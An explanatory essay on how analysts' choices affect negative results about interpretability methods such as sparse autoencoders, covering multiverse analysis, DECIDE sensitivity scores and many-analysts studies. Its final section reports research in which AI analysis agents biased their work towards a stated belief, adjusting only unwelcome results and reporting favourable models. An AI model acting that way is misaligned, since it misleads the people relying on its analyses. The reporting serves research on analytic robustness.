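# How robust negative results about interpretability methods are to analysts' choices

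## What a negative result about an interpretability method claims

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Developers design the training process, but they do not write the procedures the trained network uses, and they almost never know what those procedures are. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a person understands a network's decision-making when knowing its mechanisms lets them predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or reach some other practical goal such as controlling it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lists detecting unsafe behaviour and dishonest reasoning as one use of interpretability.

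Sharkey and colleagues divide the reverse engineering of a network into three steps: break it into parts, form hypotheses about what the parts do, and test the hypotheses. Since 2018, a series of papers has tested the interpretability methods themselves, and many of the results have been negative. A negative result here is a finding that a method fails, that it adds nothing over a baseline (the simpler or established method used for comparison), or that a test detects nothing. Even an experiment without mistakes can give a negative result that another competent researcher, making different reasonable choices, would not have obtained.

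### The methods

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The intermediate numbers are the model's activations. Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so the vector at any depth is a running sum of the earlier layers' outputs. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, call this sum the residual stream. Researchers studying activations therefore have to choose which layer and token to examine.

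A saliency map scores each part of one input, such as each pixel of a photograph, by its importance to the output. The simplest version is the gradient $\partial S/\partial x$, which measures how much a slight change to a pixel in the input $x$ would change the network's score $S$ for a class.

A probe is a small classifier, often linear, that researchers train on a model's activations to detect a labelled property, such as whether a prompt asks for help with something harmful. An accurate probe shows that this information can be read from the activations, but not that the model uses it. Zhang and colleagues apply this caution to probing in general.

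Single neurons make poor units of explanation, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite an activation vector as a combination of a few active units from a large dictionary. Each unit is a latent (many papers say "feature"). For an activation vector $x$, in the notation of Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, an encoder computes

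$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

and a decoder then rebuilds the original vector:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The vector $a$ holds one number per latent, and most of those numbers are zero. The function $\sigma$ keeps them from going negative and helps to keep them sparse. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction in activation space that belongs to one latent. In a common version, training adjusts the $W$ and $b$ terms to minimise

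$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert a\rVert_1,$$

where the first term penalises a bad reconstruction, the second penalises heavy use of the dictionary, and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between them. Zhang and colleagues give 16 to 128 times the length of $x$ as the typical size of the dictionary. Note that nothing in this formula refers to human understanding. The hope is that sparse latents will turn out to be ones a person can make sense of.

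Steering means changing a model's activations while it runs to change its output. The usual method replaces an activation vector $z$ with $z+\alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength and $v$ is a direction associated with some concept. One way to get $v$ is to take the average activation on prompts that show the concept and subtract the average on prompts that show its opposite. Another is to use the direction of an SAE latent.

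Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting its activation to zero or to an average value, then measures how the output changes. Researchers test circuits by ablating components or by replacing their activations with those from a different input. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that is said to produce a behaviour, and it counts as faithful if the behaviour survives when everything outside the subset is ablated or replaced in this way. Zhang and colleagues point out that a circuit is always relative to a behaviour, a metric and a pair of contrasting inputs, all of which someone has to choose.

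### Three kinds of negative result

Most of the recent disputes concern a method that loses to a baseline. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested SAEs as a source of inputs for probes. They also found that simple methods without SAEs achieved similar results in finding misleading correlations and poor-quality data, tasks where SAEs had at first looked promising. The researchers say they cannot discount SAEs' usefulness on other tasks. Because a result like this is a comparison, it can change when somebody finds a better baseline, even if the SAE stays the same.

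Other papers report that a method gives much the same output on a random network as on a trained one. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, drew saliency maps for trained image classifiers, replaced the learned weights with random numbers, and drew the maps again. The maps from a method called Guided Backpropagation did not change, but plain gradient maps did. A map that stays the same when the learned weights are removed cannot help us find out what the network learned. This is a stronger failure than performing worse than another method, because showing it requires no comparison between methods. It does require a measure of how similar two maps are and a judgment about how much similarity counts as failure.

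The remaining kind of negative result comes from an evaluation that finds nothing, or that finds an explanation unfaithful to what the model did. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) is a post-mortem on two methods for explaining language models, one of which infers meaning from the model's attention patterns. Both looked plausible under standard tools, but when the researchers tested the underlying assumptions, they found that much of the apparent meaning came from structural properties of the models and datasets. When an evaluation finds nothing, how much that result shows depends on the evaluation's sensitivity. For example, an audit that detects a hidden behaviour in three of every ten models that have it would pass the other seven.

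Negative results of all these kinds redirect research. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues announced that their interpretability team at Google DeepMind would give fundamental SAE research a lower priority, after SAE-based probes had done worse than ordinary linear ones in the team's experiments and other groups had also reported failures. By December the team was advising others to start every problem with the simplest methods and add complexity only if those failed. But a contribution to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls SAEs a valuable tool.

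### From a few settings to a general verdict

A decision about where to put researchers needs a general claim, something like "method M does not help". An experiment supplies something narrower. Written out, the argument from one to the other goes like this:

1. Researchers ran M in settings $c_1, \dots, c_k$.
2. In none of those settings did M beat the baseline.
3. Those settings are a fair stand-in for the other reasonable ways of using M.
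4. Therefore M does not help.

A paper's results can establish the first two premises but not the third, which makes the generalisation. For SAEs, that generalisation covers many possible setups. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes SAEs for every layer of ten language models, trained on three sites within each layer, in two dictionary sizes and at two levels of sparsity, with a wider range at selected layers. A researcher who has chosen one of these still has to decide which latents to use and how, and that decision can matter a good deal. On a steering benchmark whose makers had found SAEs relatively ineffective, Arad and colleagues discarded the latents that had little effect on the model's output and got results two to three times better, though still well below what plain prompting achieved.

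The task is also one of the analysts' choices. Smith and colleagues had expected a probe built from a few SAE latents to hold up better on unfamiliar data than a probe on the raw activations. The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that even an SAE that decomposed activations perfectly might give no such advantage, so the lack of one is little evidence about SAEs in particular. Smith and colleagues wrote that, in hindsight, they were much less sure whether even an optimal SAE should win. They kept their practical conclusion, and had reason to, because people want to detect harmful intent and the probe on raw activations did so better and with fewer resources. But the experiment is much better evidence that SAEs are the worse tool for this job than that they fail to find the model's concepts.

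A single case in which M helps would refute the claim that M never helps. But researchers observe only a score on a finite test, and a high score can be luck, so it does not prove that M helps.

Take an invented case. A research group tries 20 configurations of an SAE probe on a test set of 400 questions, and compares the best of them with one standard probe. Suppose that all 21 probes are in truth equally good, and that each would be right 80 percent of the time over an unlimited supply of questions. On 400 questions the standard error of each score is

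$$\sqrt{0.8\times 0.2/400}=0.02,$$

or 2 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of 20 such scores will be about 83.7 percent on average. As for the comparison, any of the 21 probes is as likely as any other to come top, so the standard probe does so one time in 21 (setting ties aside). The other 20 times, or about 95 percent of the time, the group can report that an SAE probe beat the baseline. If it tests the winner again on fresh questions, the expected score is back at 80 percent.

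Two precautions remove the illusion. The group can choose its winner on one set of questions and score it once on another. It can also try 20 configurations of the standard probe, which lowers the chance that an SAE probe comes out on top to one half if the two methods are equally good. Even careful people can easily neglect the second precaution. *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, by the same team as *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, reports that the team had wanted SAEs to win, that promising SAE results repeatedly tricked them at first, and that the improvements disappeared when they tried hard to find a strong baseline.

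The same arithmetic can produce a negative result. If a group tries 20 baselines against a single off-the-shelf SAE, a baseline will come out ahead 95 percent of the time, again with no real difference between them. A group that tries too few configurations can also miss a real success. If one of the 20 SAE configurations is truly better than the standard probe and the group picks three of the 20 at random, it will miss the better one 85 percent of the time, however carefully it scores the three it picked.

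A success that passes both precautions shows that M can help in at least that setting, while even a clean failure shows only that M did not help in the settings tried. Failures support a broader claim as those settings become more numerous, more varied and closer to what M's advocates would have chosen. But knowing that M can help somewhere may be worth very little. Smith and colleagues observe that one success may not carry over to less hand-picked cases, that one failure may reflect a badly suited task, and that even several successes may not justify the effort of developing the method. They based their own decision on a combination of repeated failures, known defects in SAEs, and the difficulty of finding convincing successes for a technique that had received so much work.

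### Sampling error, random seeds and analyst choice

The luck in the invented example is sampling error, meaning that a different set of 400 questions would have given different scores. This error shrinks predictably as the test grows, and using 1,600 questions would halve the standard error to 1 point.

Training an SAE usually starts from random weights and takes the data in random order, both set by a number called the seed. Retraining with a new seed can produce a somewhat different SAE, with a somewhat different score on the same questions. Testing on more questions doesn't remove this random-seed variation, but analysts can account for it by training with several seeds and reporting the spread of scores.

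An analyst choice is a decision in a study that a competent researcher could defensibly have made another way, such as the layer, the metric, the baseline, or the rule for selecting latents. Adding questions or seeds doesn't reduce its influence, because the same decision applies to every question and every run. Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, showed the influence of such a choice by comparing two kinds of training algorithm for an image classifier. When they tuned only the learning rate, the older kind outperformed Adam, a newer algorithm. When they also tuned one more of Adam's settings, the difference vanished. Statistical significance did not guard against this, because the intervals around the scores described only the runs they had made, not the settings they hadn't searched. Cooper and colleagues also doubt that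 probability is the right way to describe such decisions, because nobody draws a search range at random from a known distribution.

Economists have measured how much results vary between analysts. In the study reported in *Nonstandard Errors* (Menkveld, 2024), 164 teams tested the same hypotheses on the same data. The title refers to the uncertainty that differences between researchers add to the ordinary standard error. According to *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), the spread across those teams was comparable to the statistical uncertainty within any single analysis. Averaging over more teams can reduce the uncertainty that comes from their differing choices, but the sampling error of the one dataset they share remains, according to *Single-Dataset Meta-Analysis For Many-Analysts And Multiverse Studies* (2025). If an interpretability paper reports a confidence interval from one layer,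 one metric and one baseline, that interval covers only sampling error and perhaps variation between seeds. Measuring the uncertainty from the analysts' choices requires running the study again with those choices changed, which multiverse analysis does systematically.

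## How multiverse analysis works and where it misleads

A multiverse analysis repeats one study many times, each time with a different defensible set of analyst choices, and reports all the results. Each complete set of choices is called a specification (some researchers say "universe" or "pipeline"). Social scientists developed the method because a published paper usually shows the result of only one specification, so readers cannot tell what the others would have given.

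### From researcher degrees of freedom to the multiverse

In 2011 the psychologists Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn wrote about "researcher degrees of freedom", the choices open to a researcher when collecting and analysing data. Someone who tries several analyses and reports only the one that worked will often report an effect that doesn't exist, much like the invented group that tried 20 SAE probes.

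The statisticians Gelman and Loken pointed out that the trouble can arise without any such search. As *ForkSCOPE* (2026) summarises their argument, a researcher who runs only one test can still report an invalid p-value if the data influenced the choice of test. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no effect.) Different data would have led the researcher to a different test, which had its own chance of a false alarm. Gelman and Loken used the phrase "garden of forking paths" for the analyses a researcher might have run. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, stress that the phrase describes ordinary research, including their own, and is not an accusation of misconduct.

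Steegen, Gelman and two colleagues proposed multiverse analysis in 2016. They tested it on a study that had found that ovulation shifts women's voting preferences differently depending on whether they are single. The original researchers could have defined high fertility in five ways, predicted the next period in three and separated single women from the rest in three. They also had three options for excluding women based on cycle length and two based on how sure a woman was of her dates. Those options multiply to 270 combinations, and 210 remained after Steegen's team dropped the inconsistent ones. Some of the 210 analyses gave statistically significant results and others did not, with no pattern the team could see.

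Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson published a similar method, specification curve analysis, in 2020. They used it to re-examine a claim that hurricanes with more feminine names kill more people. Seven decisions, such as how many of the deadliest storms to leave out, gave 1,728 specifications, and support for the claim depended on such choices.

Both studies cast doubt on a positive finding, but the method can also support a negative one. In 2017 Rohrer and two co-authors used a specification curve to test whether birth order affects narrow personality traits such as risk taking. For almost all the traits, the vast majority of specifications showed no significant difference. A sceptic who disagreed with one of their choices could check the results without it.

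### The procedure

*Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026) gives a step-by-step guide to multiverse analysis. Analysts first fix the question and the quantity they will compare across specifications. For an SAE probe, this quantity might be its accuracy on unseen data minus that of a baseline probe. They then list the decisions and the defensible options for each, drawing on a literature review, a panel of experts, or independent teams who each submit the analysis they prefer. A specification is defensible if it could pass peer review as the only one in the paper.

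The number of specifications grows quickly as decisions are added. If the decisions are the layer, the dictionary size, the rule for selecting latents, the baseline and the metric, and each has four options, there are $4^5 = 1{,}024$ specifications. *Understanding and Supporting Debugging Workflows in Multiverse Analysis* (Gu, Jun and Althoff, 2023) uses the same count to illustrate this growth and cites an estimate that real multiverses contain between hundreds and hundreds of thousands of analyses.

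Next, analysts remove the invalid combinations. Short and colleagues insist on judging whole specifications, because options that are reasonable separately can be unsuitable together. For example, an aggressive rule for discarding outliers and a complicated statistical model may each be fine, but using both on a small sample can give unstable results. Other combinations are unavailable because, for instance, Google DeepMind released its wider range of SAEs only at selected layers. Short and colleagues ask analysts to record each exclusion with its reason and to register the whole plan before running it.

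Analysts then run every remaining specification, or a sample if there are too many. Gu and colleagues found that debugging is a serious obstacle at this stage, since an error may appear only under a particular combination of options. Code can also do the wrong thing without producing an error message. Such bugs are especially dangerous for negative results, because a method broken by a bug in one branch looks just like a method that fails there.

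A density plot of the results shows how often each size of estimate occurs, but not which choices led to it. A specification curve lines up the estimates from smallest to largest and marks the choices behind each one underneath. This works well until there are too many estimates to read, and Simonsohn's team drew only 250 of their 1,728. Linde, Sun and Chan (2026), in *IPMAN*, instead draw a tree. Their algorithm repeatedly splits the specifications by whichever choice best separates high estimates from low ones, then prunes the splits that explain little. On a reduced hurricane multiverse of 144 specifications, the tree shows that a single combination of four choices systematically gives negative estimates. Readers can then consider whether that combination is defensible.

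Specification curve analysis also provides a p-value for the curve as a whole. Rohrer and colleagues note a dispute over what this p-value means and whether its null hypothesis is sensible. Either way, it does little to support a negative result, because failing to detect an effect across the whole curve doesn't show that the effect is absent.

### Modal share and flip rate

When each specification ends in a verdict, two numbers can summarise how far the verdicts agree. Let $N$ be the number of specifications and $n_c$ the number that give conclusion $c$. The modal share is the fraction that give the most common conclusion:

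$$\frac{\max_c n_c}{N}.$$

The flip rate $F$ is the probability that two specifications drawn at random give different conclusions. There are $N(N-1)$ ways to draw one specification and then another, and in $n_c(n_c-1)$ of them both give conclusion $c$. Therefore

$$F = 1-\frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}.$$

Suppose that a group compares an SAE probe with a baseline under ten specifications. The SAE probe loses in six (negative), ties in three and wins in one (positive). The modal share is $6/10 = 0.6$, and the flip rate is

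$$F = 1-\frac{6\times5+3\times2+1\times0}{10\times9} = 1-\frac{36}{90} = 0.6.$$

The modal share and the flip rate are equal here by coincidence. If the other four specifications had all been wins, the modal share would still be 0.6, but the flip rate would fall to about 0.53 because those four would all agree with one another.

Both numbers depend on how the analysts sort results into conclusions. If the question is only whether the SAE probe beats the baseline, ties and losses both count as failures. The same ten results then split nine to one, with a modal share of 0.9 and a flip rate of 0.2, and the negative verdict looks far more robust. If the group instead keeps the three categories but accepts a wider margin as a tie, three of the six losses might become ties, leaving three losses, six ties and one win. The modal share and the flip rate are both still 0.6, although the most common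 conclusion has changed from "worse" to "no different". Readers therefore need the counts and the sorting rule as well as the two summary numbers.

### Why the share is not a probability of truth

A modal share of 0.6 means that 60 percent of specifications gave the negative verdict, not that the verdict has a 60 percent chance of being right. Hall and colleagues, who surveyed multiverse plots in 2022, called the second reading the "illusion of probability". Rohrer and colleagues reject it because some specifications may be more likely than others to be correct and because specifications are statistically dependent on one another.

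The modal share depends on which specifications the analysts choose to list. Suppose the six negative specifications in the earlier set of ten use logistic regression, which has a setting for how strongly to penalise large weights, and the other four use a simpler probe without that setting. If the group now lists two penalty strengths instead of one, and the choice doesn't change any verdict, the six negative specifications become twelve. The modal share rises from 0.6 to $12/16 = 0.75$ and the flip rate drops to about 0.43, even though the group has learned nothing new about SAEs.

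The specifications also share their data. If all ten use the same 400 test questions, and the SAE probe happens to do unusually badly on those questions, all ten results are affected. An ordinary standard error on the modal share therefore makes no sense, because it assumes the specifications are independent samples. Even a flip rate of zero can mislead. If the true gain is 1 percentage point, every specification may show no difference simply because the test is too small to detect it.

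Hall and colleagues recommend treating any result that occurs in even one specification as a possible outcome. Rohrer and colleagues accept this reading only if every included specification is justified, and they concede that it's usually unattractive because researchers want to confirm things. Under this reading, the one win among the ten SAE probes would mean that SAEs may help in some setting. But that win is also the best of ten scores, so the group should test it again on new questions before drawing conclusions from it.

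### Which specifications belong together

Most criticism of multiverse analysis concerns which analyses to include. Del Giudice and Gangestad argued in 2021 that two options can both be defensible without being interchangeable. For example, psychologists score some tasks by the proportion of correct answers and others by a measure that corrects for a bias towards one answer. Both scores are standard, but they measure different things, so a disagreement between them doesn't show that either result is fragile. Likewise, an SAE probe's accuracy on familiar data measures something different from its accuracy on unfamiliar data. As Short and colleagues describe Del Giudice and Gangestad's framework, analysts compare alternatives on a criterion, such as whether they measure the same thing or estimate it with similar precision. They keep equivalent alternatives together and exclude those that are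 nonequivalent and harder to justify. If the analysis is exploratory, they may also include alternatives they are uncertain about.

Rohrer and colleagues find these distinctions sensible in theory but hard to apply. They expect uncertain cases to be common, and they worry that researchers who haven't registered a plan may call two analyses equivalent when that suits their conclusion. They also think that which analyses to include depends on the purpose. Someone criticising a published study can fairly include analyses that answer different questions, provided the original researchers might plausibly have run them, but someone who wants to answer one question should leave those analyses out.

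A dispute over teenagers' screen use shows how much analysts' choices can affect a conclusion. In 2019 Orben and Przybylski ran specification curves on three large surveys and concluded that any association between digital technology use and adolescent well-being is small. Twenge and colleagues questioned some of their decisions, ran their own specification curve on the same surveys, and in 2022 reported a substantial negative association between social media use and well-being among girls. Both conclusions can be true, because the association can be small on average but large for one group and one activity. The second analysis is therefore weak evidence against the first one's general claim, but a good reason not to apply that claim to girls on social media.

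*A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) re-examines three well-known multiverses using causal graphs, which are diagrams of what affects what, and includes only specifications that fit a graph someone would defend. One verdict of fragility remained, another had come from specifications that fit no such graph, and the third verdict reversed. Three cases are too few to show how often fragility is an artefact of which specifications are included, but they do show that this choice can change the verdict.

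Modrák criticized multiverse analysis more harshly in a July 2026 paper, accusing it in the title of abdication of responsibility and manufacturing of doubt. Rohrer and colleagues describe how an analyst can abdicate responsibility by running every combination of control variables found in the literature to avoid defending any assumption about causes. A multiverse can manufacture doubt if it includes enough poor specifications to make a sound finding look unreliable. Poor specifications can distort a negative result about SAEs in either direction, because badly tuned SAEs add failures and badly tuned baselines make SAEs look more successful.

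According to Linde and colleagues, Modrák's review found that about a quarter of multiverse analyses focus on the spread of the estimates and pay less attention to the specifications behind them. Most do attend to the specifications, so this is a criticism of a common way of using the method more than of the method itself. Linde and colleagues also adopt Modrák's idea of evaluating specifications after the run, since no plot can show whether a choice was valid. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) recommends multiverse analysis for computational social science. It describes the purpose as finding the conditions under which a result stays stable, weakens or changes direction, not declaring the original finding wrong. It urges researchers to run the multiverse on their own studies rather than leave this to others after publication.

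The largest recent dispute is over a study of political science by Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025) with 3.6 billion specifications. They counted how many estimates were significant in each direction and concluded that results in the field are not robust. Auspurg objected that many of the specifications were unjustified, some because they violated the assumptions of regression analysis. The estimates were more stable when most of the unjustified specifications were removed. Ganslmeier and Vlandas replied that their method lets researchers see openly which assumptions and decisions matter most. Linde and colleagues note that this defence is closer to studying specifications than to counting estimates, but add that the original study included a supplementary analysis of where the variation came from.

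Auspurg is more convincing about the headline conclusion. Nobody can vet 3.6 billion specifications one by one (at one second each it would take 114 years), and a count that mixes valid models with invalid ones doesn't measure disagreement among competent analysts. But removing specifications is also an analyst's choice, and a critic could remove those with inconvenient results. Excluding a model is fair if the reason would hold whatever result the model gave, and a violated statistical assumption can be such a reason.

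### How DECIDE ranks decisions

To measure which choices matter in a multiverse, analysts often fit a regression that predicts each specification's result from its choices, and treat the coefficients as measures of importance. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues, 2026) shows that this regression can fit badly. On the hurricane multiverse, it explained only about half of the variation (adjusted $R^2$ of 0.490), so its coefficients describe a poor approximation of results the analysts already have in full.

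Their alternative, DECIDE, uses the results directly. To score one decision, it groups specifications that agree on everything else, measures how much the results vary within each group, and then summarises across the groups. Let $f(j,b)$ be the result when the decision takes option $j$ and all the other choices, the background, are $b$. With variance as the measure of spread and the mean as the summary, the total importance of decision $i$ is

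$$T_i = \operatorname{mean}_b\big[\operatorname{Var}_j f(j,b)\big].$$

Reversing the order gives the main effect,

$$M_i = \operatorname{Var}_j\big[\operatorname{mean}_b f(j,b)\big],$$

which captures only the part of the decision's influence that is the same on average whatever the background. The difference $T_i - M_i$ is due to interactions with other decisions. Divided by the variance of all the results, $T_i$ and $M_i$ are the Sobol' indices that engineers and modellers already use for sensitivity analysis.

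Rewolinski and colleagues illustrate the difference with three two-way decisions. Switching either of the first two always changes accuracy by 5 percentage points, up or down depending on the other. Switching the third always changes accuracy by 4 points in the same direction. Two values 0.05 apart have a variance of $0.025^2 = 0.000625$, so DECIDE gives the first two decisions a total importance of 0.000625 each, compared with $0.02^2 = 0.0004$ for the third. A regression without interaction terms gives the first two an importance of exactly zero because their positive and negative effects cancel. All the other methods in the comparison, including several based on random forests, also wrongly ranked the third decision first.

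The same thing happens in real data. In the hurricane multiverse, whether analysts took the logarithm of storm damage had the third-largest total importance of the seven decisions, but only 0.1 percent of that importance was a main effect. An analyst who looked only at average effects would have dismissed the choice as harmless. The choice of how to measure a name's femininity ranked last, even though it seems central to the question.

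In a real multiverse, the true importance of each decision is unknown, so Rewolinski and colleagues tested stability instead. They fixed one decision at a time and checked whether the importance ranking of the others stayed the same. On the fertility data, the average rank correlation was 0.91 for DECIDE's total importance and 0.65 for regression. A method that fits a random forest reached 0.88 when it counted interactions, and both it and DECIDE scored 0.84 when they left interactions out. Most of the improvement over regression on these data therefore doesn't depend on counting interactions.

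DECIDE can also work on verdicts. Let $f$ be 1 when a specification gives a negative verdict and 0 when it doesn't. For a decision with two options, the variance within a group is 1/4 if switching changes the verdict and 0 if it doesn't, so $T_i$ is a quarter of the share of backgrounds in which switching flips the verdict. This is much more informative than the overall flip rate because it shows which decisions the verdict depends on. For example, if every flip comes from the choice of baseline, readers only need to argue about the baseline.

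Averages can hide rare cases. Rewolinski and colleagues built an artificial multiverse of 4,096 specifications in which one decision cut accuracy by 30 points, but only when six others were all set a certain way, so the drop occurred in only 32 specifications. That decision ranked last of twelve by mean and variance, but first by the largest range found in any group. Someone asking whether a method ever works needs the second ranking, because a choice that makes the method work in only a few settings would barely change the mean and variance.

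DECIDE can rank only the decisions that analysts listed, and leaving one out can change the scores of the rest. It also uses the result of every specification, which takes little compute for a regression on survey data but much more when each specification requires training another SAE. Rewolinski and colleagues suggest estimating the scores from a designed subset of specifications, but leave that for future work.

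## What happens when many analysts study the same data

In a many-analysts study, the organisers recruit independent teams, give them the same dataset and question, and let each team analyse the data as it thinks best. They then compare the teams' estimates and conclusions. The spread shows how far a published result might have differed if another competent team had done the work. It also reflects how popular each choice is, whereas a multiverse analysis counts every listed combination once and covers only the choices that the team running it thinks of. Many-analysts studies take a lot of labour. According to *When AI Analysts Disagree*, the 164 finance teams in *Nonstandard Errors* put in the equivalent of about 27 years of work.

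### The first studies

In 2018 Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams the same data on soccer referees and asked whether dark-skinned players were more likely to get red cards. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports that 20 teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. The modal share, or the fraction of teams that reached the most common conclusion, was 0.69. The flip rate, or the chance that two randomly chosen teams disagreed, was 0.44.

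Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues did something similar with brain scans in 2020. According to *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*, 70 teams received scans of 108 people making risky decisions and answered nine yes-or-no questions about whether activity in a certain brain region tracked a certain feature of the task. Even with the same teams and data, agreement varied widely between questions. *The Failure of Blobology*, a commentary on the study, reports that the share of teams answering yes ranged from 5.7 to 84.3 percent. On the question with the fewest yes answers, 66 of the 70 teams said no. On the most divisive question, 26 said yes and 44 said no.

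*Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau et al., 2022) reports 89 conclusions from 71 teams that tested whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. The teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 conclusions, supported it in 23, and judged it untestable with the data in 12, which gives a flip rate of 0.55. Slightly more than half of the numerical estimates were not significantly different from zero, about a quarter were significantly negative, and 16.9 percent were significantly positive.

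Analysts sometimes disagree less than this. Researchers submitted 38 separate analyses for *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*, a study of a technique that measures brain activity with near-infrared light. On one of the datasets, at least 80 percent agreed on five of the seven hypotheses.

It is hard to estimate from many-analyst studies how much analysts typically disagree. A review in *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* (2024) found only three such studies in the social sciences that reported every analyst's estimate and standard error in common units, and they covered only five hypotheses. Organisers may also have chosen questions on which analysts were unusually likely to disagree.

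### One hundred published claims

Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland et al. (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (*Nature*), dealt with the selection problem by sampling. They drew 100 studies dated 2009 to 2018 from a stratified random sample covering economics, psychology, political science and neighbouring fields. They took one claim from each study that rested on a statistically significant result, and at least five analysts independently reanalysed the original data. Altogether, 457 analysts produced 504 reanalyses.

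Each analyst first ran whatever analyses seemed best and drew one conclusion about the claim. Each then produced a single statistic, sometimes under instructions such as which data to exclude, so that the organisers could compare it with one number in the original paper. The organisers converted these statistics where they could into Cohen's $d$, which for two groups is the difference between their averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups.

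| Agreement with the original study | Share of reanalyses | Share of studies in which every reanalysis agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate within 0.05 of the original $d$ | 34% | 5% |
| Estimate within 0.20 of the original $d$ | 57% | 23% |
| Same conclusion | 74% | 34% |

The two 34 percent figures match by coincidence. Conclusions held up much better than exact estimates. Of the reanalyses, 24 percent found no effect or were inconclusive, and only 2 percent found an effect in the opposite direction.

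The last column depends heavily on the number of analysts, because each additional analyst might disagree. If all claims were equally robust and each analyst had an independent 74 percent chance of agreeing, all five would agree $0.74^5 \approx 22$ percent of the time. The actual share was 34 percent, which suggests that disagreement was concentrated in some claims. In 80 of the 100 studies, more than half of the analysts supported the original conclusion.

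All 100 claims were positive, so the study measures how often a positive finding becomes negative or inconclusive, but not how often the reverse happens. The two rates could easily differ, because researchers and journals that favour significant results will tend to publish the specification with the larger estimate. The reanalyses are consistent with this, with a median $d$ of 0.35 against 0.43 in the originals, although Aczel and colleagues note that the new analysts may have leaned towards smaller effects. To learn how often negative results change, organisers would have to give teams a sample of published negative results to reanalyse.

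All the analysts agreed on nearly half of the claims from experiments but on fewer than a third of those from observational data. Results were not visibly more robust when samples were large or when analysts rated their own statistical expertise highly. The analysts had read the original papers, which could have pushed them towards the published method or towards trying something new. The organisers dropped studies whose results they had tried and failed to reproduce with the original method, so the literature as a whole may be less robust than this sample.

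### Which choices cause the spread

*The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics* (Huntington-Klein, Pörtner and colleagues, 2025, accepted by the Journal of Economic Literature) investigated which stages of the research process make analysts' results differ. In it, 146 teams estimated how eligibility for DACA, a US programme that gave work permits to some undocumented immigrants who had arrived as children, affected a person's chance of working full-time. Every team did the task three times. In the first round, the teams chose their own design. In the second, the organisers told them to compare eligible people aged 26 to 30 with otherwise similar people aged 31 to 35, before and after the programme began. In the third, the teams used the same design with data that the organisers had already cleaned.

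The organisers measured disagreement by the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the estimates, giving more weight to more precise estimates. The range was 3.1 percentage points in the first round, rose to 4.0 with the shared design, and fell to 2.4 with the shared data. None of these changes was statistically significant in the preregistered tests. The result is therefore better evidence that a shared design does not guarantee agreement than that it reduces it.

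One reason is that most teams departed from the second-round instructions in at least one detail. A few selected non-veterans instead of veterans, apparently because they misread a code in the data. The teams that followed the definition of the eligible group exactly produced much of a second cluster of higher estimates, close to what most teams later found in round three. Huntington-Klein and colleagues conclude that economists should scrutinise data cleaning as closely as they do statistical models.

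Round three is more directly relevant to negative results. Almost every team now had the same 17,382 observations and the same design, and the middle half of the unweighted estimates lay between 3.1 and 5.8 percentage points. Yet only 64 percent of the teams reported a statistically significant effect. The estimation method, the use of sampling weights and the calculation of standard errors explained about a third of the variation in significance. One of the other teams, working alone, could have published "no significant effect" from an estimate much like everyone else's.

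### AI agents as analysts

In 2026 several groups replaced the human teams with AI agents, language models that write and run analysis code. Bertran and colleagues used four models on three datasets, including the soccer data, and specified in advance the exact quantity to estimate. They varied the prompt, from one that called the hypothesis implausible to one that encouraged the agent to search for a specification that supported it. Of 4,946 runs, 67 percent passed an audit by another AI model with access to the full transcripts. Estimates from the runs that passed still varied widely, and on one dataset they differed in sign. Depending on the dataset, agents supported the hypothesis 34 to 66 percentage points more often under the most encouraging prompt than under the most sceptical. Prompts that only called the hypothesis plausible or implausible had a modest effect.

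In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave each agent a short statement of belief, such as a view for or against immigration, and told it to analyse the data rigorously. They never asked for a particular result. Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, looking at the earlier results as it went, and then chose one of the 100 models to report.

The immigration data allow a comparison between the agents and human researchers. In 2022, Breznau and colleagues found no significant link between researchers' characteristics and their results, but Borjas and Breznau later found one among 42 teams with a stated view on immigration. The average estimates of teams with opposing views differed by 0.028. Those of agents with opposing beliefs differed by 0.020, or 72 percent of the human gap. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the data so that immigration had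 no real connection with welfare attitudes, a gap of 0.008 remained.

In the logs, agents with opposite beliefs got nearly identical results in the first round, and the gap arose as they reacted to those results. When two agents found similar negative associations, the anti-immigration agent took its result as evidence for its belief, while the pro-immigration agent attributed its result to differences between countries and adjusted for them. Adjusting for such differences is legitimate, but doing it only when the first result is unwelcome introduces bias. At the end, the agents also tended to report a model that supported their belief more than their average model did.

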